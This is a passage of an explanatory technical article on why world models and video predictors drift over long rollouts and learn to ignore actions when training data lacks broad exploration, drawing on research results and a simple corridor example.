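# Why generative sequence models struggle with multi-step prediction when training data lacks broad exploration

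## What are generative sequence models, and what does multi-step prediction ask of them?

A generative sequence model learns from recorded sequences how likely each possible next item is, given the items so far. In a language model, the items are words. When the items are video frames or a robot's sensor readings, the model can forecast physical events by taking in the last few seconds and predicting the next frame or reading, then the one after that. Engineers want such forecasts because they let a robot or a game-playing program try out actions in simulation, where mistakes do no harm.

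A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions taken in it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics. If the training recordings show only a narrow range of behavior, a world model's forecasts can drift away from reality after a few steps or show events that would never happen. The obvious remedy is to record an agent trying many things in many places, which is much harder with a robot in a kitchen than in a toy maze.

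### An agent in a corridor

An agent, meaning anything that acts, stands in a corridor ten cells long and can step left or right. The *state* is the complete condition of the environment at one moment, here the number of the cell where the agent stands. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver, such as a camera picture of the nearest wall. If every stretch of wall looks alike, the picture does not show which cell the agent is in, and the agent has to rely on its record of earlier pictures and steps. The *action* is the step it takes.

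A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far. It can involve chance, as in "step right with probability 0.95". The *transition* is the environment's rule for what happens next. If the floor is slippery and one step in ten fails, stepping right from cell 4 takes the agent to cell 5 with probability 0.9 and leaves it in cell 4 with probability 0.1.

A world model is supposed to learn the transition, which is a property of the corridor. But every recording also reflects the policy of the agent that chose the actions in it, which is called the *behavior policy*.

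### Video predictors, recurrent simulators and latent models

A *video predictor* takes in past frames and outputs the pixels of future ones, often without taking actions as input. Early deep-learning versions were deterministic, so they gave a single prediction even when several futures were possible. If a ball might bounce left or right, a network minimizes squared error by predicting a faint blur in both places. Later versions added a random variable, so that each sample gives one definite future. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that these early stochastic predictors typically output 10 to 30 frames at resolutions below 256 × 256 pixels. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classifies large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as video predictors when people use them for forecasting.

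A *recurrent simulator* carries a hidden state, which is a summary of the past that it updates at each step. *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues, 2017) describes one built at DeepMind for Atari games, 3D mazes and a car-racing game. At each step, the network encodes the latest frame, combines it with the latest action and the old hidden state to form a new hidden state, and decodes the next frame from the new state. The hidden state is a pair of learned vectors with 1,024 numbers each, not the true state of the game, and any information that does not fit into it is lost to later predictions.

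A *latent world model* makes predictions in a compressed space. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is a well-known example, in which one network compresses each frame into a short code, a second predicts future codes from past ones, and a controller picks actions using the outputs of both. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) uses state-space models in which the next compressed state depends only on the current one and the action. These models can therefore predict many steps ahead without the slow step of rendering frames. But compression can lose information needed to choose actions. In Zhu's extreme case, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, so the next code is perfectly predictable but useless for choosing an action.

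Today's systems are often latent models too, but with a transformer in place of the recurrent core. The transformer keeps the codes of recent frames and weighs them all again for each new prediction, rather than compressing the past into one summary. It can use details from any frame in this context window but has no access to earlier frames. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind model with a window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, in the video game Minecraft.

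A diffusion model generates the next frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in stages (four per frame in Dreamer 4, against 64 or more in typical diffusion models), so the result is a sharp sample of one possible future instead of an average over several. Many video generators clean up a whole clip as one block. That works for making films, but a player can only act partway through if the model produces frames in order and accepts an action before each one. Such a model contains the same feedback loop as the recurrent simulators of 2017.

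### Building a long forecast from single steps

Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $h_t$ for the whole history of observations and actions up to that moment. The probability of a future $H$ steps long then splits into single steps:

$$p(o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+H}\mid h_t,\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})=\prod_{k=1}^{H}p(o_{t+k}\mid h_{t+k-1},\,a_{t+k-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact if the actions are fixed in advance, since otherwise a later action could contain information about an earlier observation. A perfect one-step predictor would therefore forecast perfectly any number of steps ahead, which is why it seems reasonable to train on single steps and hope for good long forecasts.

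Training usually does just that. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability $p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ of each observation that really came next, and every history $h_t$ in the recordings is true. At forecasting time the true $o_{t+1}$ does not exist yet, so the model's own prediction (marked with a hat) takes its place:

$$\hat o_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t,a_t),\qquad \hat o_{t+2}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t,a_t,\hat o_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad\dots$$

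A multi-step forecast of this kind is called a *rollout*. A latent model runs the same loop but feeds back codes instead of frames. If a model of the corridor wrongly places the agent in cell 6, its next prediction starts from cell 6, and nothing in the loop corrects the mistake. The *one-step error* is the error of a single prediction made from a true past. *Compounding error* is the growth of that error along a rollout, as each prediction builds on earlier mistakes.

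Chiappa and colleagues call a transition observation-dependent if its input is the real frame and prediction-dependent if its input is the predicted frame. Training can mix the two in any proportion, but only prediction-dependent transitions are possible once the simulator is in use.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Some models only have to continue a video in a way that could have happened. In the corridor, a smooth walk in either direction meets that requirement.

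Predicting under the usual behavior is stricter, because the model has to give the right probabilities for an agent that keeps acting as it did in the recordings. Suppose the recorded walker steps right 95% of the time. From cell 4, the next cell is 5 with probability 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9), 3 with probability 0.045, and 4 again with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend on both the corridor's rule and the walker's habits, and a model can reproduce them exactly without separating the two. Zhu points out that predictors that don't receive the current action as input average over the behavior in the data, which limits their use for planning and control.

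Predicting under a chosen action means saying what would happen if the agent took that action now, whatever it normally does. If the walker steps left from cell 4, it ends up in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and in cell 4 with probability 0.1, regardless of how often it usually steps left. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks the difference with notation from the study of causation: a decision-maker needs $P(\text{future}\mid h_t, do(a))$, where $do(a)$ means that someone sets the action from outside, and not merely $P(\text{future}\mid h_t)$.

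They give two conditions for learning the former from recordings. The first is that nothing hidden influenced both the choice of action and its result. For example, a walker might see obstacles that the camera misses and turn back whenever one lies to the right. The recordings would then never show a step right running into an obstacle, and a model trained on them would learn that stepping right is safer than it is. The second condition is that the recordings contain the relevant actions in the relevant situations. If the walker never turned back at cell 7, no recording shows what happens after turning back there. The behavior policy's *support* is the set of state-action combinations it produces with non-zero probability, and *coverage* is how fully the training data samples the combinations on which someone will query the model.

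Broad exploration is needed to meet this coverage condition. When the task is to produce a plausible continuation or predict the usual behavior, ordinary recordings are already samples of what the model has to predict. A model that takes actions as input may still not have learned the harder task, because it can become less sensitive to that input during training.

Chiappa and colleagues tested the two kinds of prediction separately. Their Atari recordings came from a trained game-playing agent that acted at random one time in five. In one test, the simulator predicted 100 or 200 steps ahead using actions from further recordings of that agent. In another, a person played the simulator as a game, which tests how well it predicts the results of choices the agent would not have made.

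### Pixel accuracy and planning success

The commonest accuracy score for predicted frames is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take and MSE is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. A higher score is better, and each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels and a typical error of 0.01 gives 40. Because a still scene is easy to predict, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports how many decibels a rollout gains over a forecast that repeats the last frame. A gain of zero or less means the rollout is no more accurate than that forecast.

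PSNR weighs all pixels equally, even though some matter more to a task than others. If a frame of 224 × 224 pixels shows a white ball 4 pixels wide and 4 high on a black background, a forecast that omits the ball but gets everything else right still scores about 35 decibels. After fine-tuning on new tasks, Hansen and Wang's model scored between 35 and 38 decibels just for compressing and restoring a real frame, so the missing ball would barely stand out from the compression noise.

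*Planning success* measures how useful the model is for choosing actions, rather than how accurate its predicted picture is. A *planner* uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions and picks the best. The agent carries out some or all of that plan in the real environment (or a trusted simulator), observes the result and replans. The score is the share of trials in which it reaches the goal, or a task score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A related measure, *regret*, is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. Planning success depends on the planner and the difficulty of the goal as well as on the model, so a low score does not by itself show that the model is at fault. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports prediction error and planning success side by side, partly because small changes in the picture can decide the task yet barely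 affect the error.

A predicted video can look realistic and still lead to a poor choice of action. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a sharp, convincing video shows a robot arm bringing its tip to the target, but the real arm misses when it performs the same action. A corrected model draws the arm blurred and ghosted, yet the planner that uses it picks the best available action, so its regret is zero. Across the paper's tests, the visual quality of a video did not identify the decisions with low regret.

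### Expert, play and exploratory data

*Expert data* records skilled, goal-directed behavior that mostly succeeds, such as a walker going straight to the exit in the corridor. Robotics has a lot of it because people collect demonstrations for robots to imitate. *Play data* records varied interaction without one fixed task, such as someone picking up, dropping and pushing objects. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) value play data because it includes kinds of contact that demonstrations leave out, such as missed grasps and slips.

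*Exploratory data* is meant to be the broadest, with many different actions tried in many different states. The simplest source is an agent that acts at random, though it may stay near its starting point and never reach the far end of the corridor. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) describes a world model of retro video games that trains first on data from a random agent and then on data from a second agent built to explore.

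Hansen and Wang compared several of these sources on ten tasks that were new to their model, with 50 recordings per task from each source. Random and expert data gave almost the same pixel accuracy, 2.7 and 2.8 decibels above the repeat-the-last-frame forecast, but their planning scores were 0.23 and 0.36. Human play gave higher pixel accuracy, at 3.9 decibels, and no better planning than expert data. Although the planning scores are rough, with only three trials per task, Hansen and Wang have a sensible explanation for the pattern: planning toward a goal mostly tests the model near the paths that lead there, where expert data is dense. A good planning score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the result of any action in any situation.

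The amount of exploration a world model needs matters because exploration is easier in simulation than on real robots. Yin and colleagues observe that earlier work needed large amounts of interaction data with broad coverage to train effective latent world models. They add that researchers often gathered this data in simulation, and that real robots struggle to match the scale. Hafner and colleagues describe earlier world-model agents, such as Dreamer 3, as accurate only in narrow environments, but they attribute this limit to the architecture rather than the data.

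The ten-cell corridor has twenty state-action pairs, so an experimenter can record each one many times. A robot arm with a camera has too many to list. If reliable prediction under chosen actions requires data on nearly every pair, then dependence on exploratory data limits world models to simple, low-dimensional environments that a few numbers can describe completely. If a model can apply what it learned about stepping left in cell 3 to cell 7, the limit is looser, but how much looser is an empirical question.

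## How does a small error grow over a long forecast?

Suppose a model of the corridor gives positions in meters instead of cell numbers, and each one-step prediction is within a centimeter of the truth. After fifty steps, the forecast might be off by ten centimeters, by half a meter, or by more than the length of the corridor. The size of the error depends partly on whether nearby states in the environment converge or diverge over time, and partly on whether the model stays accurate after its forecast starts to drift.

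### The error recursion

Let $s_k$ be the true state after $k$ steps, $\hat s_k$ the predicted one, and $E_k$ the distance between them, with the same actions in both cases. Let $e$ be the largest one-step error, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the environment can stretch the distance between two states. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the growth of $E_k$ by asking where the real environment would go from the predicted state $\hat s_k$. The model's next prediction lies within $e$ of that point. The point itself lies within $L E_k$ of the true next state, because the environment has stretched the old gap by at most $L$. Adding the two distances gives

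$$E_{k+1}\le L\,E_k+e,\qquad E_0=0.$$

So $E_1\le e$, $E_2\le e+Le$, $E_3\le e+Le+L^2e$, and after $H$ steps

$$E_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $He$ when $L=1$. With $e=0.01$, the bound takes these values:

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

At ten steps the three cases are hard to tell apart. With $L=0.9$, old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive, and the total never passes $e/(1-L)=0.1$. The corridor has $L=1$ away from its ends, because two walkers who both step right stay the same distance apart. With $L=1.1$, the earliest errors matter most because they have the longest time to grow, and those from the first ten steps account for 62% of the total at step 50. Halving $e$ doubles the usable length of a forecast when $L=1$, but adds only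 about seven steps to a fifty-step forecast when $L=1.1$.

Li and colleagues expect $L$ to exceed 1 in chaotic systems and in robot tasks with a lot of contact. A few millimeters' difference in where a finger touches a cup can decide whether the cup slides or tips over.

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that $e$ stays the same wherever the rollout goes. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a version of the bound that also covers random transitions in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition of an accurate model requires the same accuracy in every state and for every action. A model trained on narrow recordings rarely meets that condition, because its one-step error tends to be larger where it has little data.

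A small change to the recursion shows how much this matters. Suppose the one-step error is 0.01 on the recorded path and rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. Then

$$E_{k+1}\le L\,E_k+0.01+0.1\,E_k=(L+0.1)\,E_k+0.01.$$

The error bound for an environment with $L=1$ is now the same as the earlier bound for $L=1.1$, so after fifty steps it is 11.6 instead of 0.5. Poor coverage can therefore make errors grow exponentially even when the environment itself does not amplify them.

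The formula also gives an upper bound, and real errors may stay well below it. They stop growing once the forecast is as wrong as the environment allows, and errors from different steps can partly cancel. When $L=1$, fifty errors of 0.01 in independent random directions typically add up to about 0.07, rather than the 0.5 they would reach if they all pointed the same way. Errors in video models seem to cancel less than one would hope. *LongForcing* (2026) tracked the average value of each channel in the compressed code of generated videos and found that 20 videos shared a direction of drift.

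In the proof by Asadi and colleagues, $L$ can be either the environment's stretching factor or the model's own, whichever is smaller. A smoother model can therefore limit how fast errors grow, but too much smoothness makes its forecasts less useful. *LeHami* (2026) reports that two standard kinds of predictor contracted their rollouts in all five environments tested. In the extreme case, forecasts from different starting points merge, which makes them stable but useless. The paper's alternative uses a structure from classical mechanics that lets a cluster of nearby states change shape during a rollout but preserves its volume. In four of the five environments, it predicted long-range position more accurately than the other predictors compared.

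### Training on true inputs and on predictions

Researchers call training only on recorded inputs *teacher forcing*. In later use, the model has to continue from its own predictions, and researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* that a predicted input may even be "fake", meaning it could never occur in the environment, such as a Pong frame with two faint balls.

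Training a model on its own predictions, with the recorded outcomes as the correct answers, can reduce error in a long forecast but can also teach the model false transitions. Suppose a recorded walker steps right twice, from cell 4 to 5 to 6, and the model wrongly predicts 6 after the first step. Training then feeds in cell 6 with the action "right" and gives 6 as the correct answer, because the walker was in cell 6 after the second step. The model learns to cancel its earlier mistake, which improves this rollout, but it also learns that a step right from cell 6 leads to cell 6, when it normally leads to cell 7. If training adjusts both predictions together, it can also correct the first one, which is the better fix.

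Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed this kind of training for models too limited to represent their environment perfectly. A model's ability to correct itself was more tightly related to planning performance than its one-step error was. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a related problem in three trained versions of a small world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three for distant goals. Compounding error may not be the cause, since the paper's tentative explanation is that accurate models led the planner to make overly large moves and overshoot.

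### The Atari simulators of 2017

Chiappa and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. They recorded five million training frames and one million test frames of their partly random agent playing ten Atari games. Each training segment began with ten real frames to set the simulator's hidden state, and the simulator then predicted the next 15. Depending on the training scheme, the simulator received its own prediction of the previous frame instead of the real one in 0%, 33%, 46%, 67% or 100% of those 15 steps, and some schemes raised this share during training. The researchers averaged the error of the 100-step forecasts over 10,000 sequences and judged the 200-step forecasts from videos.

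Simulators trained only on real frames did poorly in most games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the fish on screen soon vanished and no new ones swam in. In Qbert, only the background remained after a few steps. Training only on predicted frames gave the lowest long-term error, and fish in Seaquest appeared in the right place more often. However, it made short-term predictions less accurate, mostly by blurring objects.

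Training on seven predicted inputs in a row also gave better long forecasts than training on seven that alternated with real frames, because a simulator that receives a real frame every other step never has to predict more than two steps ahead. But when Chiappa and colleagues lengthened the training forecasts to 75 steps, accuracy fell drastically in some games, and the ball in Pong could suddenly switch to a different pattern of motion.

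The proposed explanation is that a network has limited resources, so long training rollouts push it to learn how the whole game evolves at the expense of exact detail. In Breakout, the ball went missing. This barely affected the pixel error, so training only on predictions scored as well over the long term as the mixed schemes. The preferred scheme for Breakout, Ms Pacman, Qbert and Space Invaders was still a mixture.

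The human-play test used Breakout, Freeway and Pong, where the actions are simple enough that it seemed reasonable to expect some generalization. People could play for longer on simulators trained with a mixture than on those trained only on their own predictions, which were more fragile in states missing from the training data. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that models with higher long-term accuracy on test recordings are at greater risk of overfitting to the training policy. A possible reason, as in the corridor example, is that every correction pulls the model toward where the recorded agent went. The difference in play was a general impression from three games rather than a careful measurement, and some of the play went well, including one person's 500 steps of simulated Pong with correct scoring.

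They also noticed that their simulators sometimes predicted an event from a sequence of actions that had always accompanied it in the training data, instead of from its real cause. For instance, if an agent always jiggled its paddle just before a new ball appeared, a simulator could learn that jiggling produces balls. Acting at random one time in five does little to prevent this, because it varies only single steps. The chance of even five random choices in a row is about 1 in 3,000.

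The trade-off between short and long training rollouts still appears in recent models. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) trained a latent world model with rollouts of different lengths and measured how often planning succeeded on distant goals. The success rate was 32% with one-step training, 69% with five steps and 37% with ten, though these are averages over only three planning runs and are reported without error bars.

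### Stabilizing today's video models

Video generators that work in chunks have their own versions of these schemes. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes teacher forcing as the standard first training stage. Diffusion forcing adds noise to the recorded frames so that the model trains on damaged inputs, but random noise only roughly resembles the model's own mistakes. In self forcing, the model generates each training chunk from chunks it generated earlier. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that this method treats the earlier chunks as fixed to keep training manageable. Training therefore cannot use an error in a late chunk to directly correct the early chunk that led to it.

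Removing the mismatch between training and use does not fully prevent errors from growing. *Trajectory Forcing* reports that models trained on their own output still produce color shifts and blurring.

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score. They started from Ctrl-World, an existing model that predicts five frames at a time for three cameras. In each round of training:

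1. The model generates up to nine clips from its own output, so that its history contains realistic damage.
2. From that point, it generates 16 alternative continuations.
3. A score measures how closely each continuation matches the real recording.
4. Training moves the model toward the better continuations and away from the worse ones.

The researchers tested the result on held-out recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, with forecasts 14 clips long, or about 11 seconds. PSNR rose from 23.0 to 24.4 decibels for the external cameras and from 17.8 to 19.4 for the camera on the robot's wrist. Human raters preferred the new videos to Ctrl-World's 80% of the time. Both models' predictions still got worse as the forecast went on.

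Most of the gain may come from training on damaged histories rather than from the scoring. When Bardhan and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of histories but only to reproduce the real frames, it came within about 0.2 decibels of the full method on ten-clip forecasts.

They argue that drift is "not a data sufficiency problem", because ordinary recordings, however many there are, never contain the model's own faulty outputs. That is right about exposure bias, but the method can only train on action sequences that somebody has already carried out, because the score requires a real recording of the same actions. It can help the model keep a bowl's shape consistent while the robot repeats a demonstrated motion, but it provides no evidence about a motion that nobody recorded.

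The improved rollouts were useful for training a robot's policy, at least in a small test. Bardhan and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 50 of them and tested it on a real robot. The robot had to pick up one of four blocks, with five trials per block. Average task progress was 0.67, compared with 0.56 after fine-tuning on Ctrl-World's rollouts and 0.35 before any fine-tuning.

### Predicting several steps at once

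A model can also avoid using its own predictions as input. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate function for each forecast length. The ten-step function, for example, takes the true current state and ten actions and outputs the state ten steps later. The multi-step model was generally more accurate than a one-step model on three small control tasks, except over short horizons in one of them.

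They also tried both models on Breakout, using 100 recorded games from a trained agent that sometimes acted at random. The one-step model did well for three steps and then deteriorated quickly. At ten steps it never placed the ball correctly in the test examples, while the multi-step model got the paddle right and sometimes the ball. The multi-step model's error still rose slightly as the forecast got longer. The researchers call these results preliminary.

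The 2019 paper by Asadi and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect multi-step models to have an advantage over one-step models. When an agent uses a one-step model to estimate its total reward over $H$ steps, an error at step $h$ can affect all the later steps, so the bound on the estimate's error multiplies it by $H-h$. The bound for a multi-step model, which uses a separate function for each number of steps ahead, has no such factor. The advantage lasts only if the error of the $h$-step function grows slowly with $h$. The bound also averages over states and actions from the agent's own policy. Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation as training one.

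Li and colleagues replaced the separate functions with one network that accepts an action sequence of any length, and trained it only on the accuracy of the final state or frame. In one test, on a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 55 numbers, the network's mean squared error after 100 steps was 5.8. The error was 17.5 for a model with built-in physics trained on single steps, and 49.5 for a recurrent model trained to predict at most three steps ahead.

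Retraining the recurrent model to predict up to 100 steps ahead cut its 100-step error from 0.78 to 0.30 on a rescaled measure. That is close to the new network's 0.27, so most of the improvement came from the training target rather than the architecture. The recurrent model's one-step error rose from 0.14 to 0.34, the same loss of short-term accuracy in return for long-term accuracy that the Atari simulators showed.

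A model can predict distant frames directly and still produce the intermediate ones. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes one that predicts a whole trajectory at once. Its internal codes for different future moments influence one another, but no decoded state is fed back as input. It had the lowest long-horizon error and the highest planning success of the methods compared on four visual control tasks, and it planned more than three times as fast as the step-by-step baseline.

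Li and colleagues say that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty. The network has to learn the combined effect of a whole action sequence, which gets harder as the sequence gets longer. It also needs evidence about sequences instead of single actions. The corridor has 1,024 possible ten-step sequences. A walker who steps right 95% of the time produces ten rights in a row about 60% of the time, and ten lefts in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. A one-step model could forecast ten steps left by chaining together a few recorded left steps from different cells, but a direct model has to generalize from other sequences.

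Models generalize somewhat, but they lose accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their network on a skilled policy mixed with random segments. When they tested it on purely random actions, its 100-step error rose from 0.27 to 0.61. They did not test whether the network's predictions help a planner.

### Unstable systems, missing forces and collapsing codes

Drift depends on the system's own dynamics as well as on coverage. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that these dynamics were the strongest factor in their experiments. Their main test system had a state of three numbers that a matrix updates at each step. They varied the matrix's eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance dies out or grows, much as $L$ does. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the error leveled off after a few steps. The error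 got worse quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Where the error did level off, the forecasts were in most cases already useless for control by then.

Random noise in the system raised the overall error but did not make forecasts diverge faster. When Lambert and colleagues increased the state from 3 variables to 81 while keeping the dynamics comparable, the baseline error also rose, but the error did not grow faster over the forecast. This counts against the idea that high dimension by itself causes compounding error, although 81 directly measured variables in a linear system are very different from a camera image.

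The experiment provides little evidence about action coverage. Each recorded trajectory used a new random rule for how actions affected the state, so no model could have learned that effect, however much data it had. Lambert and colleagues also left out the shifts in data that occur as an agent learns. Their ranking of causes applies only to the factors they varied.

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that discussions of compounding error usually overlook what kind of error compounds. A kinematic description of motion includes only positions, velocities and accelerations, while a dynamic one also includes causes such as mass, friction and contact. They claim that world models continue a motion without modeling the forces behind it.

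They tested Dreamer 3, trained on a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value and measured how far each step of the body's vertical motion departed from continuing at the same velocity. In the physics simulator, these departures grew as the floor became more slippery, and the walker's reward fell from about 650 to 200. In Dreamer 3's rollouts, the departures stayed the same at every friction level.

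Because a model trained only on normal friction is unlikely to predict motion on slippery floors, Schäfer and colleagues trained another copy on the full range of friction. Its rollouts were just as insensitive to friction. If that result holds up, covering the relevant conditions in training is not always enough. But the model saw only five observations before each rollout. These span 125 milliseconds, less than one stride, and may not reveal how slippery the floor is. The difference between the model's response and the simulator's was also within the statistical uncertainty in this control. Over 64 steps, the model's rollouts departed from constant-velocity motion about 30 times as much as real physics did, so they were not simply smooth continuations. The evidence that the model is insensitive to friction is stronger than the evidence for the broader claim, but it comes from only one walker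 and one family of models.

Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, looked inside a video model of Minecraft as its forecasts broke down. They measured the *effective rank* of its hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in use. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th direction, computed from the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, then

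$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions are used equally and near 1 when one direction dominates. It dropped sharply at about the frame where the picture became incoherent.

Chen and colleagues trained this model in a single pass through 18,000 recordings of 1,200 frames each. The effective rank in long forecasts peaked after about 10% of the data, then declined. They suspect the model increasingly learned to copy neighboring frames, which works well when little changes from one frame to the next. Adding a training term that spreads the hidden states more evenly raised an image-quality score from 44 to 72 in the better of two variants.

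The experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that more recordings would not fix drift. A model that has seen more of the data has also had more training updates, so the two effects are mixed. Low effective rank may also be a symptom rather than the cause, since training the model directly to raise it produced no improvement over the baseline. The image scores measure how a video looks, not whether it follows from the player's actions. Because all 18,000 recordings followed one collection protocol, the experiment tested the effect of more data rather than more varied data.

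## Why can a model learn to ignore the actions it is given?

A world model can be badly wrong from the first step, before errors have had time to compound, because it has learned what usually happens in a state instead of what a particular action does there. The model receives the action as an input, but when the behavior policy almost always takes the same action in the same state, using that input barely improves predictions on the recordings and so barely lowers the training loss.

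### The average over the usual actions

Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the behavior policy chooses $a$ in $s$. Averaging the true transition over the policy's choices gives the *marginal transition*:

$$T^\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

$T^\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the best forecast of the next state for someone who knows how the policy usually acts but not which action it took this time. Nam and colleagues point out that a model trained on such recordings can end up predicting $T^\pi(s'\mid s)$ whatever action it receives, a failure called *action marginalization*.

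Suppose the corridor is 100 cells long and dry, so every step succeeds, and the recorded walker steps right 99% of the time. A model that always predicts a move to the right is correct on 99% of single steps, both in these recordings and in new ones of the same walker. It is off by two cells on the remaining 1%, so its average error is 0.02 cells per step. If every step had that error, a 20-step forecast would be off by at most 0.4 cells.

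Now a planner uses the model to predict where the agent will be after 20 steps left from cell 50. The agent would end up in cell 30, but the model predicts cell 70, which is 40 cells away. Each step adds two cells of error, which didn't show up in the average over the recordings.

Most models output probabilities, so training can detect finer differences than right or wrong. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, calculates the smallest loss that a predictor must suffer if it does not look at the action. On recordings from the behavior policy, that loss is the mutual information between action and outcome, meaning how much the action tells you about what follows. In the dry corridor each move reveals the step that caused it, so the loss equals the unpredictability (entropy) of the action itself:

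$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\pi(a\mid s)$$

| Recorded steps to the right | Single steps predicted correctly without the action | Extra loss per step, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

At 50%, ignoring the action raises the loss so much that almost any training procedure would correct it. At 99%, the correct model's loss is only slightly lower, but training should still eventually find that model if it has only cell numbers to predict. Camera images make this harder because there is much more to predict, while knowing a discrete action can never reduce the loss by more than the action's own unpredictability. If noise leaves a tenth of a bit of uncertainty in each pixel of a 224 × 224 frame, the loss for the whole frame is about 5,000 bits. Knowing the action reduces that by only 0.08 bits, and a network can easily achieve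 a larger reduction by predicting shadows more accurately.

The planner weights the two directions differently than the training loss does. If the planner tries left and right equally often, the model that predicts $T^\pi$ has a loss of 3.3 bits per step instead of 0.08.

When the walker steps right 100% of the time, the correct model, in which a left step leads left, has no advantage over one in which every step leads right. Both give probability 1 to everything in the recordings, so their losses are equal after any number of steps. A model in which a left step sends the walker back to cell 1 fits just as well.

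Yu shows how much reward a decision-maker can lose because of this. Suppose the recorded action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the untried one gives 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another. The recordings are identical in both environments, so a learner must use the same rule in both, and its regret will be at least 1/4 in one of them. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin achieves that minimum, while copying the recorded behavior risks a regret of 1/2. Trying the other action once would reveal which environment the learner is in.

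The variety of actions within each state matters, and the overall mix can hide a lack of it. A walker who always heads for cell 50 may step left as often as right, but in any given cell it only ever goes one way. A model could learn from these recordings that walkers drift toward the middle, without using the recorded actions. Nam and colleagues found that trained models responded less to a substituted action where the expert's goal constrained its behavior.

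### The same problem in control theory

Control engineers face a version of this problem with continuous actions. Suppose the state is a single number $x$ and the next state is $ax+bu$ plus random noise, where $u$ is the control input. If a controller always sets $u=-0.5x$, the next state is $(a-0.5b)x$ plus noise. The recorded data can determine $a-0.5b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, so a system with $a=1$ and $b=1$ produces the same data as one with $a=1.5$ and $b=2$. With the controller off, however, and ignoring new noise, a disturbance keeps its size in the first system but grows 58-fold within ten steps in the second.

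Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, studies when this ambiguity matters for an agent learning to control a linear system close to a known one. The ambiguity does no harm if all the systems that fit the data equally well have the same best controller. In that case, the agent's total extra cost, compared with the best controller for the true system, grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps. Otherwise, the extra cost grows with the square root of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

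The harmless case is fairly narrow. Liu proves that, for many systems, including the two above, it arises only when data recorded under the best controller already identify the system. The usual solution is to add random inputs. Most results for partly observed systems in the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) rely on them to recover the system's parameters.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

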